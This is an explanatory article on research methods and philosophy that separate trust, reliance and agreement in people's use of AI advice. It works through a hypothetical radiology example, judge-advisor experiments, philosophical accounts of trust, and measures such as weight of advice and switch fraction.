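# Trust, reliance and agreement as separate constructs in human-AI interaction research

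## What trust, reliance and agreement each mean

Software now advises people on many decisions, such as diagnoses, bail rulings and price estimates. Researchers in human-AI interaction study how people respond to that advice, including their trust, reliance and agreement. Trust is an attitude towards the system. Reliance is behaviour that depends on the system's output. Agreement is a match between the person's final decision and the system's suggestion. The three often occur together, and studies quite often measure one but report it as another.

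### Four doctors, one diagnosis

Suppose four doctors on different shifts read the same chest X-ray with software that suggests a diagnosis. The software suggests a collapsed lung, and all four doctors write "collapsed lung" in their reports.

Dr Amin thinks highly of the software, but it is slow to load and she has a long queue, so she reads the X-ray without opening the suggestion and finds the collapsed lung herself. Dr Brandt thinks the software is poor, but he cannot interpret the X-ray and has no colleague to ask at four in the morning, so he writes down what the software suggests. Dr Costa has never formed much of an opinion of the software. He reads the X-ray as thoroughly as he always does, sees the collapsed lung, and only then notices that the software has the same answer. Dr Dunne trusts the software. She first thinks the X-ray is normal, looks again because of the suggestion,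 and changes her mind.

| | Trusts the software | Relies on it | Agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin | yes | no | yes |
| Dr Brandt | no | yes | yes |
| Dr Costa | no | no | yes |
| Dr Dunne | yes | yes | yes |

Someone who read only the four reports would see four matches. A questionnaire would group the doctors differently. Dr Amin and Dr Dunne would get similar scores, even though the software changed one doctor's diagnosis and had no part in the other's.

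Real hospital data have the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after an AI tool was introduced. Their disagreement with the tool fell sharply over the first two years and then levelled off. The paper considers several mechanisms, including institutional incentives to side with the AI to miss fewer clots and limit liability, and leaves open whether the convergence reflects appropriate trust or excessive reliance. The rate of disagreement would fall in much the same way whether the radiologists were like Dr Dunne or like Dr Brandt.

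Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Without these two conditions, the question of trust would hardly arise. For example, a doctor who could check every suggestion instantly and effortlessly would have nothing at stake in whether the software was right. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine is the kind of thing anyone can trust. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they mostly ask people about it.

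Reliance is behaviour in which a person's decision, or the amount of checking they do, depends on the AI's output. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, often call this dependence. The test is whether a different output would have changed the decision or the checking. Had the software called the film normal, Dr Brandt would have written "normal", while Dr Costa would still have written "collapsed lung". The definition includes checking because a doctor can rely on software without changing any diagnosis, for instance by skipping her usual second look at the top of the lungs whenever the software has marked nothing there.

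Agreement is a match between the person's final decision and the AI's suggestion, whatever caused it. It is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires only two log entries, but it provides the least information about the person.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which radiologists responded somewhat like Dr Brandt, who may seem the least likely of the four. The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a piece of diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose two cases to carry inaccurate advice. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming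 from AI. But the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy, which fell steeply when the advice was inaccurate. Because the same X-ray came with accurate advice for some doctors and inaccurate advice for others, the fall in accuracy is evidence that the diagnoses depended on the advice.

A rating of one piece of advice is not quite the same as trust in a system, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a clinical decision. A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did not find lower ratings for AI-labelled advice, so the aversion to the AI label may not be stable. The original experiment still shows that a group of experts can make decisions that do not match their stated opinions.

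### The advice episode as an experiment

Most laboratory work on the subject uses some version of the judge-advisor system, a set-up that psychologists developed to study advice between people. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) named it in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The judge makes the decision and the advisor can only recommend. In the usual procedure, the judge answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The questions are often numerical, such as the year the Suez Canal opened.

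Many studies have used this set-up. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards advice with a neutral description, 48% when the description suggested high quality, and still 32% when it suggested low quality. To study AI advice, researchers use a model as the advisor and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

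In a one-step design, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and gives one answer. In a two-step design, the person answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. Only the two-step design records whether the person's first answer matched the AI's, which researchers can call an initial match. It would distinguish Dr Costa, who had the diagnosis before he saw the suggestion, from Dr Dunne, who did not, whereas a one-step design would record the same thing for both.

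Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven worked in one step and eight in two. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. The two-step group's first answers show that nearly all of its agreement existed before the readers saw the AI's output. After seeing it, the eight readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised only about 5% of the first answers that differed from the AI's.

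The AI seems to have influenced the one-step group more than the two-step group. The software displayed a red flag whenever its confidence in a finding reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare findings just below that threshold with findings just above it. One-step readers marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above. For two-step readers the figures were 25% and 40%. Because the AI's confidence differed by only a few points, these jumps suggest that the flag itself caused part of the increase, and more of it in the one-step group. A one-step study can therefore find evidence of reliance, but not from the rate of agreement alone.

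The two-step design has its own drawback, since asking for a first answer seems to change how people treat the advice. One explanation, which Yaniv et al. (2012) describe, is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's, so they give more weight to their own view. Someone who has just worked out an answer has plenty of reasons in mind. A two-step experiment may therefore understate how much people would rely on a tool that shows its suggestion from the start, as much real software does. Researchers who study reliance mostly use the design despite this drawback. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them had people answer before they saw the advice.

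### How the distinction developed

The vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from research on autopilots, process control and other automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to miss its failures, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped. Both words describe behavior, and the paper treated trust as one possible cause of it, alongside workload and risk.

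The standard account of how trust relates to reliance comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They found that earlier authors had used "trust" to mean an expectation about how another party would behave, a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, or, in a few cases, the resulting action or state of risk. To separate these meanings, Lee and See used Ajzen and Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability.

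Lee and See kept the stages apart because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect whether an operator uses automation. A researcher who defines trust as use will therefore attribute the effects of those factors to trust. Their example is operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Dr Amin is in the same position. Lee and See summed up the relation as "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They also held that operators are generally more inclined to use a system they trust and to reject one they distrust.

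Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) gave the other widely used definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. *Trust Us* suggests a simple way to connect the two definitions, in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. Under either definition, trust comes before the behaviour and is distinct from it.

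Many experimenters still measured trust by behaviour. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observes that many studies concerned with system performance define trust as reliance on another agent or compliance with it. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argued against this practice in research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to users. Studies in that field had disagreed about whether explanations increase trust. Scharowski and colleagues suggested that one reason might be that the studies were measuring different things, and they compared two of them.

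In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) paid online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Unaided workers were right 51.1% of the time, close to chance, while the model was right on 87% of the test reviews. Other groups also saw the model's prediction, some of them with a heatmap that shaded the ten words the model weighted most. Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of instances in which people followed the model's prediction. It was 78.7% with this heatmap and 73.4% with one that shaded words at random, both higher than with the prediction alone. They concluded that explanations increase trust, and that even meaningless ones do so to some extent.

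The other study, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), measured trust with a questionnaire. It had 199 people explore a graduate admissions algorithm through one of four explanatory interfaces or, in a control group, a plain list of the attributes the algorithm considered. Participants then took a twelve-question quiz on how the algorithm worked and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. The best interface raised quiz scores by almost three questions over the control group. Trust ratings for every interface were within a quarter of a point of the control group's, and none of the differences was significant. One participant thought the algorithm was reliable but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision. None of the participants made an admissions decision with the algorithm's help, so the study could not measure reliance.

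The two studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict, even though the headline findings are that explanations raised trust in one and left it unchanged in the other. One measured how often people's answers matched a machine's, and the other measured how people felt about an algorithm. It is less clear whether the choice of measure explains the different results, because the studies also differed in their task, their explanations and the role they gave participants. Scharowski and colleagues present the pair only as an illustration.

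Scharowski and colleagues warned that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people who report trust will rely on the system, or that people who report distrust will not. They also warned that researchers who record only behaviour may wrongly infer trust from use, or distrust from its absence. A questionnaire alone would mislead researchers about whether Dr Amin relies on the system, and a record of use alone would mislead them about whether Dr Brandt trusts it. Scharowski and colleagues proposed measuring both trust, with an established scale, and reliance, with a behavioural measure such as how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice.

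However, they describe Lai and Tan's figure of 78.7% as a measure of reliance, when strictly it measures agreement. The workers saw the prediction and the review together and answered once, so nobody knows what they would have said alone. With two possible answers, a person who is right 51% of the time will match a machine that is right 87% of the time on about half of the reviews by chance, provided their errors are independent. Some of the 78.7% is presumably chance agreement of this kind, so the figure cannot be read as the share of decisions that depended on the machine. The difference between groups is better evidence of reliance, because something about the real heatmap made matches more common than the random one did.

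Some recent work still follows the older usage. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* applies the judge-advisor set-up to AI aids and treats how far people move their estimates towards the advice as a behavioural measure of trust. Other recent work separates trust from reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured trust with scales and reliance by comparing what participants approved or rejected before and after a conversation with an AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as whether people act on the advice. It cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it.

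## Is trust more than reliance? The philosophical arguments

Lee and See separated trust from reliance to explain how operators use machines. Philosophers had already separated them to understand what makes it possible for one person to betray another. Most concluded that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they have never agreed on what that factor is. Whether a philosopher thinks anyone can trust an AI system depends largely on which factor they choose.

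Reliance is easier to define than trust. Goldberg (2020) defined relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process to do something as acting on the supposition that it will do so. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts this definition and gives the examples of a ticket seller, a microwave door and the tide. The person relying need not believe the supposition. Dr Brandt thinks the software is poor, but she still relies on it when she writes down its diagnosis at four in the morning.

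### Kant's neighbours

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because the people we trust can betray us, not only disappoint us. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they had relied on a habit that had nothing to do with them.

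Baier thought that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on another person's good will. In her example, customers may have no choice but to keep buying from a local shop after someone has poisoned food there. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also depend on his wanting them not to be harmed. As a first approximation, she defined trust as accepting that another person could show ill will, or a lack of good will, without expecting them to. Betrayal is possible because someone who trusts gives another person an opportunity to do harm and shows confidence that they will not take it.

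Good will is hard to define, however. If it means friendly feelings, the account leaves out the conscientious doctor who does not much like her patient. If it also covers honesty, integrity and a sense of duty, it means little more than having some decent motive. Richard Holton (1994) also argued that relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the good will of his victims but does not trust them.

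Betrayal is also an imperfect sign of trust. Katherine Hawley pointed out that Jesus knew Judas would betray him, so he can hardly have trusted Judas to be loyal, yet Judas still betrayed him. A researcher who finds that users felt betrayed by a system therefore cannot be sure that they had trusted it.

### What might turn reliance into trust

Holton proposed that people who trust take a "participant stance" towards the person they rely on. They treat that person as someone they are dealing with, not as a thing to predict or manage. They are ready to feel betrayed if the person fails them and grateful if the person comes through. Holton imagined a rock climber who can take either a companion's hand or a rope and considers them equally reliable. The climber may still have a reason to prefer the hand, because trusting the companion moves their relationship forward.

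In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones asks why people need a concept of trust when they already have the concept of reliance. She argues that people can respond to one another's dependence in a way that nothing else can. People can control a river with an embankment, but the river cannot anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's attack. A person can also recognise that someone else's plans will fail unless she acts, and treat that as a reason to act. On this account, a person is trustworthy towards someone in a given area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that they are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. To trust her is to see her as trustworthy in this sense.

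This condition excludes some people who behave exactly as others hope. A frightened employee may carefully track what his boss expects, but only to avoid punishment. If he knew he would not be punished, the boss's dependence on him would no longer motivate him. Jones makes the same point about self-interest with two characters from *The Brothers Karamazov*, a merchant and an army officer who profit together from army funds. The merchant's conduct would have looked trustworthy while the arrangement lasted, but when the officer's posting ends, the merchant keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

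On Hawley's account, as the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains it, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. They need no particular motive. Commitments can be implicit, and can come from a role or friendship as well as a promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. Someone might come to rely on the leftovers, and the colleague may be happy to share them. But if the colleague is hungry one day and eats everything, she hasn't betrayed anyone, because she never took on a commitment to feed them.

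Hawley's account also covers distrust, which other philosophers had mostly neglected. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. People don't rely on a table to tell the time, but it would be odd to say they distrust it, because a table has no commitments.

### A clock, a colleague and an AI adviser

Suppose a radiologist relies on a wall clock to finish her shift on time, on a colleague who has agreed to check her scans for blood clots, and on an AI tool that marks possible clots. One day, the clock stops, the colleague skips the scans and the tool misses a clot.

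| What trust adds to reliance | Clock | Colleague | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good will (Baier) | Reliance only | Trust, if she depends on his good will | Reliance only |
| Readiness to feel betrayed (Holton) | Reliance only | Trust, if she would feel betrayed | Depends on the user |
| Response to being counted on (Jones) | Reliance only | Trust, if she expects her dependence to move him | Reliance only, unless the system can treat her dependence as a reason |
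| Commitment (Hawley) | Reliance only | Trust, since he agreed to check | Depends on whether a machine can have a commitment |

The clock and the colleague are easy cases. The radiologist may get angry at the clock, but she has grounds for complaint only against the colleague. Each account explains this differently.

Baier's and Holton's accounts differ when the adviser is an AI. On Baier's account, the tool has no good will for the radiologist to depend on, although the people who built it may have some. Holton's condition concerns the radiologist's own state of mind, so whether the radiologist meets it is partly a question for psychologists. A user who feels wronged by a chatbot's false answer seems to meet it, whether or not the feeling makes sense.

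An image classifier clearly fails Jones's test, because it marks the same clots whether a doctor will act on the marks or delete them. A conversational assistant is a harder case. It may answer more carefully when a user says that an important decision depends on the answer, but this isn't enough to pass the test, since the frightened employee is also careful. The assistant would have to respond to the user's dependence itself, and not to something that usually accompanies it, such as wording it was trained to answer cautiously. Its answers alone would probably not be enough to tell which it was responding to.

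On Hawley's account, whom the radiologist can trust depends on who made the commitment. If the manufacturer has promised that the tool will find clots of a certain size, she can trust the manufacturer to keep that promise while merely relying on the tool. To trust the tool itself, she would have to believe that its function in the hospital gives it a commitment of its own. This is not absurd, since roles can create commitments between people, but a role normally commits someone who could understand it.

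### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), sorts accounts of trust into three families. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions or good will, and normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible for what it does. Ryan argues that AI meets neither condition. Rational accounts require only a reasoned expectation that the trusted party will perform. AI can meet this condition, but Ryan considers such an expectation a form of reliance rather than trust. He adds that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people, encourages people to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI. Al reaches a similar conclusion in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, arguing that trust has a specific function between people, which is absent when someone follows Google Maps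 or a Netflix recommendation.

Ryan's argument depends most on his rejection of rational accounts of trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals. This looks like a rational account, so Ryan would presumably refuse to call it trust. But he can dismiss all rational accounts only if he already assumes that trust requires more than a well-founded expectation under risk. Ferrario replies that applying an account of trust between people to machines is a choice that needs justification. Philosophers have found counterexamples to every leading account even for people, so none of them is an obvious standard for machines.

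Another reply concerns distrust. In *Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023), Viehoff suggests that a concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain behaviour, fit people's emotional responses, and make sense of distrust. An account that allows trust only in agents also allows distrust only of agents, so it makes poor sense of distrust towards machines. Consider a doctor who refuses to use a tool that has missed several clots. She does not rely on her table to tell the time either, but she would naturally say that she distrusts only the tool. If that is a mistake, she and researchers need another word for her attitude.

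These replies do not resolve Ryan's worry about responsibility. A hospital that tells its staff to trust a tool may well make it less clear who is responsible for a missed diagnosis. That is a good reason to use the word "trust" carefully, but it is irrelevant to what the staff think of the tool.

### Accounts of trust that include machines

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues adapted Hawley's account to AI by proposing "contractual trust", in which a person trusts a system to keep to a stated or implied contract, such as maintaining a certain accuracy on chest X-rays. The system is trustworthy if it works as it is supposed to in the setting where people use it. The contract takes the place of Hawley's commitment, so the system does not need to understand or intend anything. Defining trust by contract also makes it more specific. A doctor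 might trust software to find collapsed lungs but not to protect her patients' data, and a question about her trust in "the system" would not distinguish the two.

The account keeps the distinction between trust and reliance. Scharowski and colleagues report that Jacovi and colleagues considered "trust" appropriate when people attribute intent to an AI system, and "reliance" when they do not. On this view, if two people have equal confidence in the same chatbot, "trust" might fit the one who thinks it is trying to help, and "reliance" the one who thinks of it as a program.

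C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* departs further from the interpersonal model. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. His climber trusts the rope by climbing without thinking about whether it will hold, whereas Holton used a rope as an example of something people merely rely on. Nguyen still allows for betrayal, arguing that a phone can betray its owner in roughly the way her memory can, because she has made it part of how she thinks and acts. His account fits a common way of using AI, in which people stop asking whether the output is right. It fits Lee and See's definition less well, since someone can hold a favourable opinion of a system and still question each of its answers.

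*Caveat usor* (2023) notes that Nguyen's view is similar to that of Ferrario, Loi and Viganò in *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2020). Their multi-layer model applies to both people and AI, and its core idea is that trusting means relying without monitoring. Baier also connected trust with not monitoring, writing in her later work that trust involves cutting back on supervision and audits and letting the trusted party get on with the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them.

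### Trust as a property of reliance

In a paper published online in *Minds and Machines* in December 2025, Ferrario develops this idea into a rejection of the "extra factor" account, which treats trust as a second relation that contains reliance and something else. Ferrario argues that reliance is the only relation and that trust is a quantitative property of it, so anyone who relies on a system also trusts it to some degree. Mariarosaria Taddeo (2010) had proposed something similar for artificial agents that communicate online, and Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) extended her proposal to all reliance and gave it a mathematical form.

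In their model, trust falls as the person spends more time and effort on monitoring, and rises with the person's expected gain from relying, after allowing for possible losses. This expected gain grows with their confidence that the system will perform.

Ferrario illustrates the effect of monitoring with Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob accepts the system's correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones as well as his colleagues do. But he also compares its documentation with the latest research, asks other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build an interface for inspecting the model. He and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but he trusts it less because he monitors it more. If he learns from these checks that the system is accurate, he may later check less and so come to trust it more. Even if hospital rules require him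 to keep checking, his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in it.

The account is practical because it does not assume that machines have motives, and it gives researchers something to observe, the effort people put into checking. Ferrario suggests an experiment that would compare an ordinary diagnostic system with one that also explains its predictions in conversation. The explanations might reduce trust at first, because doctors would spend time exploring them. Trust might increase later if what the doctors learned made further checking seem unnecessary, but a single session could miss this increase.

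On this account, Dr Amin's favourable opinion of the software in the X-ray example no longer counts as trust, because trust is a property of reliance and she does not rely on the software. Dr Brandt is harder to classify. He checks nothing, which points to high trust, but he has little confidence in the software, which points to low trust. He also has no means of checking. Low monitoring is evidence of trust only when the person could have monitored more, so a researcher who used it as a measure would have to establish that first. Ferrario acknowledges that the model still needs a better account of how people form their confidence, and that nobody has systematically tested it on data.

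### Reliance as an attitude

Some philosophers also question the other half of the distinction, that reliance is only a kind of behaviour. In *What Is Reliance?* (2014), Facundo Alonso treats reliance as an attitude in its own right. Parts of Holton's and Jones's accounts above also suggest this. Holton wrote that someone who relies on an event need not believe that it will happen but has to plan around the supposition that it will. For Jones, to count on something is to build into one's plans an expectation that will leave one worse off if it proves false.

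A person can plan around a system well before making any decision that an experimenter could record. Suppose a radiologist agrees on Monday to read twenty extra scans on Friday because the new software will sort them for her. She is already relying on the software in this sense, although it has given her no output.

If reliance can be an attitude, calling trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour does not fully explain how they differ. Marušić's *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017) argues that reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. Dr Brandt has strong practical reasons to rely on the software at four in the morning, but they don't improve his opinion of it. If a hospital paid its doctors to use a tool, most would probably use it, but the payment would not give them a reason to trust it.

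Experimenters can still distinguish the attitude of trust from the act of reliance. Lee and See placed an intention between the two, and the attitude Alonso has in mind seems to belong somewhere near that intermediate stage. Researchers can keep using "reliance" for behaviour as long as they say so. But they need to be careful with questionnaires, because a person who agrees with "I would rely on this system" has reported a plan or a willingness, and that answer cannot replace a record of what they did.

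### Which arguments matter for measurement

Ryan's argument is mainly about whether "trust" is the right word for people's attitude toward an AI system. If he is right that nobody can trust one, radiologists' answers to a trust questionnaire would not change, and a researcher could relabel the score "perceived reliability" without altering the data. Researchers would still have to find out whether people with higher scores follow the system's advice more often. Al's argument and the dispute over whether a machine can have commitments are also about what to call the attitude.

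Holton's account is more useful to experimenters because it implies that two users can expect the same performance from a system but differ in whether they would feel betrayed if it failed. These users would score the same on a questionnaire about expected performance alone. Whether the feeling affects how people use AI advice is an empirical question. One way to investigate it would be to study trust and reliance with both human-like and less human-like AI, as Scharowski and colleagues suggest.

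Marušić's point about reasons supports Lee and See's argument against defining trust as use, because paying people to use a system or requiring them to use it can increase their reliance without changing their trust.

The most important question for measurement may be whether trust requires reliance. Most philosophers have assumed that it does. If so, Dr Amin does not trust the software, however warmly she speaks of it, and no study could find someone who trusts a system without relying on it, because the definition rules such people out. Lee and See's definition allows for them. Kelsall's *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) gives their definition some support by rejecting the view that trust is a form of reliance. In its version of Hawley's account, trust is a belief about what would happen if one relied on someone to keep a commitment, and a person can hold that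 belief without acting on it. A researcher who wants to find out how often trust and reliance occur separately has to use a definition that allows them to.

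## How reliance is measured

Whether a person relied on an AI system depends on what they would have done if its output had been different or absent. This is known for Dr Brandt and Dr Costa only because they are fictional. In a real hospital, each doctor writes one report on each X-ray, and nobody can tell from it what the doctor would have written without the software.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe the problem in statisticians' notation for cause and effect. D(1) is the decision a person makes about a case with AI advice, and D(0) is the decision the same person makes about that case without it. If the two differ, the decision depended on the advice. But a researcher who records one decision has only D(1) or D(0), and needs a substitute for the other.

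### Randomised advice

One solution is to assign advice to cases at random and compare the average decisions with and without it. The two groups of cases will otherwise differ only by chance, so any systematic difference between the decisions must come from the advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. An instrument called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a random selection. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the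 judge did not see it and in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the rate of matches by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

To find reliance, a researcher has to check whether decisions moved towards the advice, not only whether the overall mix of decisions changed. Where the instrument recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. Where it recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation lowered the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. Signature bonds were the more common recommendation, so the two shifts nearly cancelled out, and the judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

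The 5.6 points are also a net figure. The judge may have followed the recommendation in 5.6% of cases and ignored it in the rest, or followed it in 10% and reacted against it in 4.4%. Researchers cannot tell from the trial which happened, or identify any single case in which the judge relied on the instrument. Still, the trial shows that researchers can randomise advice in a working court, where a human has to make the final decision. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses another randomised trial of the same instrument, in Utah.

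Researchers can also randomise the content of the advice. Gaube and colleagues did this by giving some doctors accurate advice and others inaccurate advice on the same X-ray. Because every doctor receives advice, this design measures the effect of its content. A comparison with no advice would also include the effect of receiving any advice at all, which might prompt a doctor to look at the X-ray more carefully.

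Randomising case by case works only if advice on one case does not affect decisions on later ones. A judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may learn to predict them, and so be influenced by the instrument even when researchers withhold its output. The trial would then understate reliance. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), tested for this carry-over and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience with the tool.

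Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating several effects separately. The immediate effect compares people receiving assistance for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect compares people who have had assistance all along with people receiving it for the first time. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. To estimate these, a trial would give some people the tool throughout, give others no tool, and have the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. Wang and Baiocchi define the effects in terms of outcomes, such as patients' health, but researchers could compare decisions in the same way. The skilling effect seems especially relevant to reliance, because a doctor who has stopped practising a skill may depend on the tool in a way that researchers couldn't detect from any single decision.

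### Weight of advice

Most laboratory studies take a simpler route. In a two-step design, the person's first answer stands in for the decision they would have made without advice. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth £200,000, an AI system estimates £240,000, and the buyer settles on £210,000. She has moved £10,000 of the £40,000 between her estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her estimate and 1 if she had adopted the system's.

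A person's first answer is an imperfect stand-in for the final answer they would give without advice, because people sometimes revise an estimate just because someone asks them again. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* checked for this in an experiment where 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display, first alone and then after a recommendation. In a fifth of the trials, the program asked for a second answer without giving a recommendation, which provides a baseline for how much second answers improve without advice. In the other trials, the weight of advice changed with the quality of the recommendations. It averaged 0.57 at first, fell to 0.32 when the experimenters made the recommendations less accurate, and recovered only to 0.46 when they restored the original accuracy.

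The weight of advice formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate, so researchers usually discard these cases. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, dropped 2.33% of its answers for this reason. The loss is small in most experiments on numerical estimates, but the formula cannot measure reliance when the advice matches the first estimate. Near-matches can produce misleadingly large values. If someone's first estimate is 50, the advice is 51 and the final estimate is 53, the weight of advice is 3, although the estimate has hardly changed.

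A similar problem arises when the final estimate falls outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. If the house buyer overshoots to £250,000, her weight of advice is 1.25, and if she moves away from the advice to £190,000, it is −0.25. Some researchers use absolute distances, which turns −0.25 into 0.25 and makes it look as if she moved towards the advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used absolute distances but avoided this error by removing the 3% of cases that fell outside the range.

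Others keep such cases but count values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. In the colour experiment, 26% of the values fell outside this range, probably in large part because people cannot place a slider exactly where they want it. Truncating these values produced tall peaks at 0 and 1 that were not in the raw data, as if people had often completely ignored or completely adopted the advice.

An average weight can mislead even when every value is in range. Someone who ignores the advice in 70% of cases and adopts it in 30% has the same mean, 0.3, as someone who always moves three-tenths of the way. An average also gives every case equal influence, however close the advice was to the person's own view. Suppose a person moves 1 point towards advice that is 1 point away, and later moves 2 points towards advice that is 10 points away. The two weights are 1 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6. If a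 straight line through the origin is fitted to the size of each move against the distance to the advice, its slope is 0.21, because the more distant advice has more influence on the fit. The slope handles near-matches and overshooting better, but it mainly describes how people respond to advice that is far from their own view.

The fitted approach also works with several advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with help from an "enterprise" AI, a "personal" AI or both. The enterprise AI's fitted weight was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79) when people saw it alone. When they saw both, the weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the person's own first forecast. The simple ratio cannot separate the two advisers' influence, since a single revision may bring someone closer to both at once.

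### The switch fraction

A diagnosis has no halfway point between "collapsed lung" and "normal". For choices like this, researchers count how often people change their answer to the AI's:

switch fraction = number of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer / number of cases in which their first answer differed from it

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) measured how often people switched to an AI system's answer when it differed from their own first answer. The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about logical reasoning, and the AI system was right on two-thirds of them. When their first answers differed from the AI's, participants switched 45.3% of the time on average.

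Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formally define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. The reliance level is undefined if the two are the same. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice.

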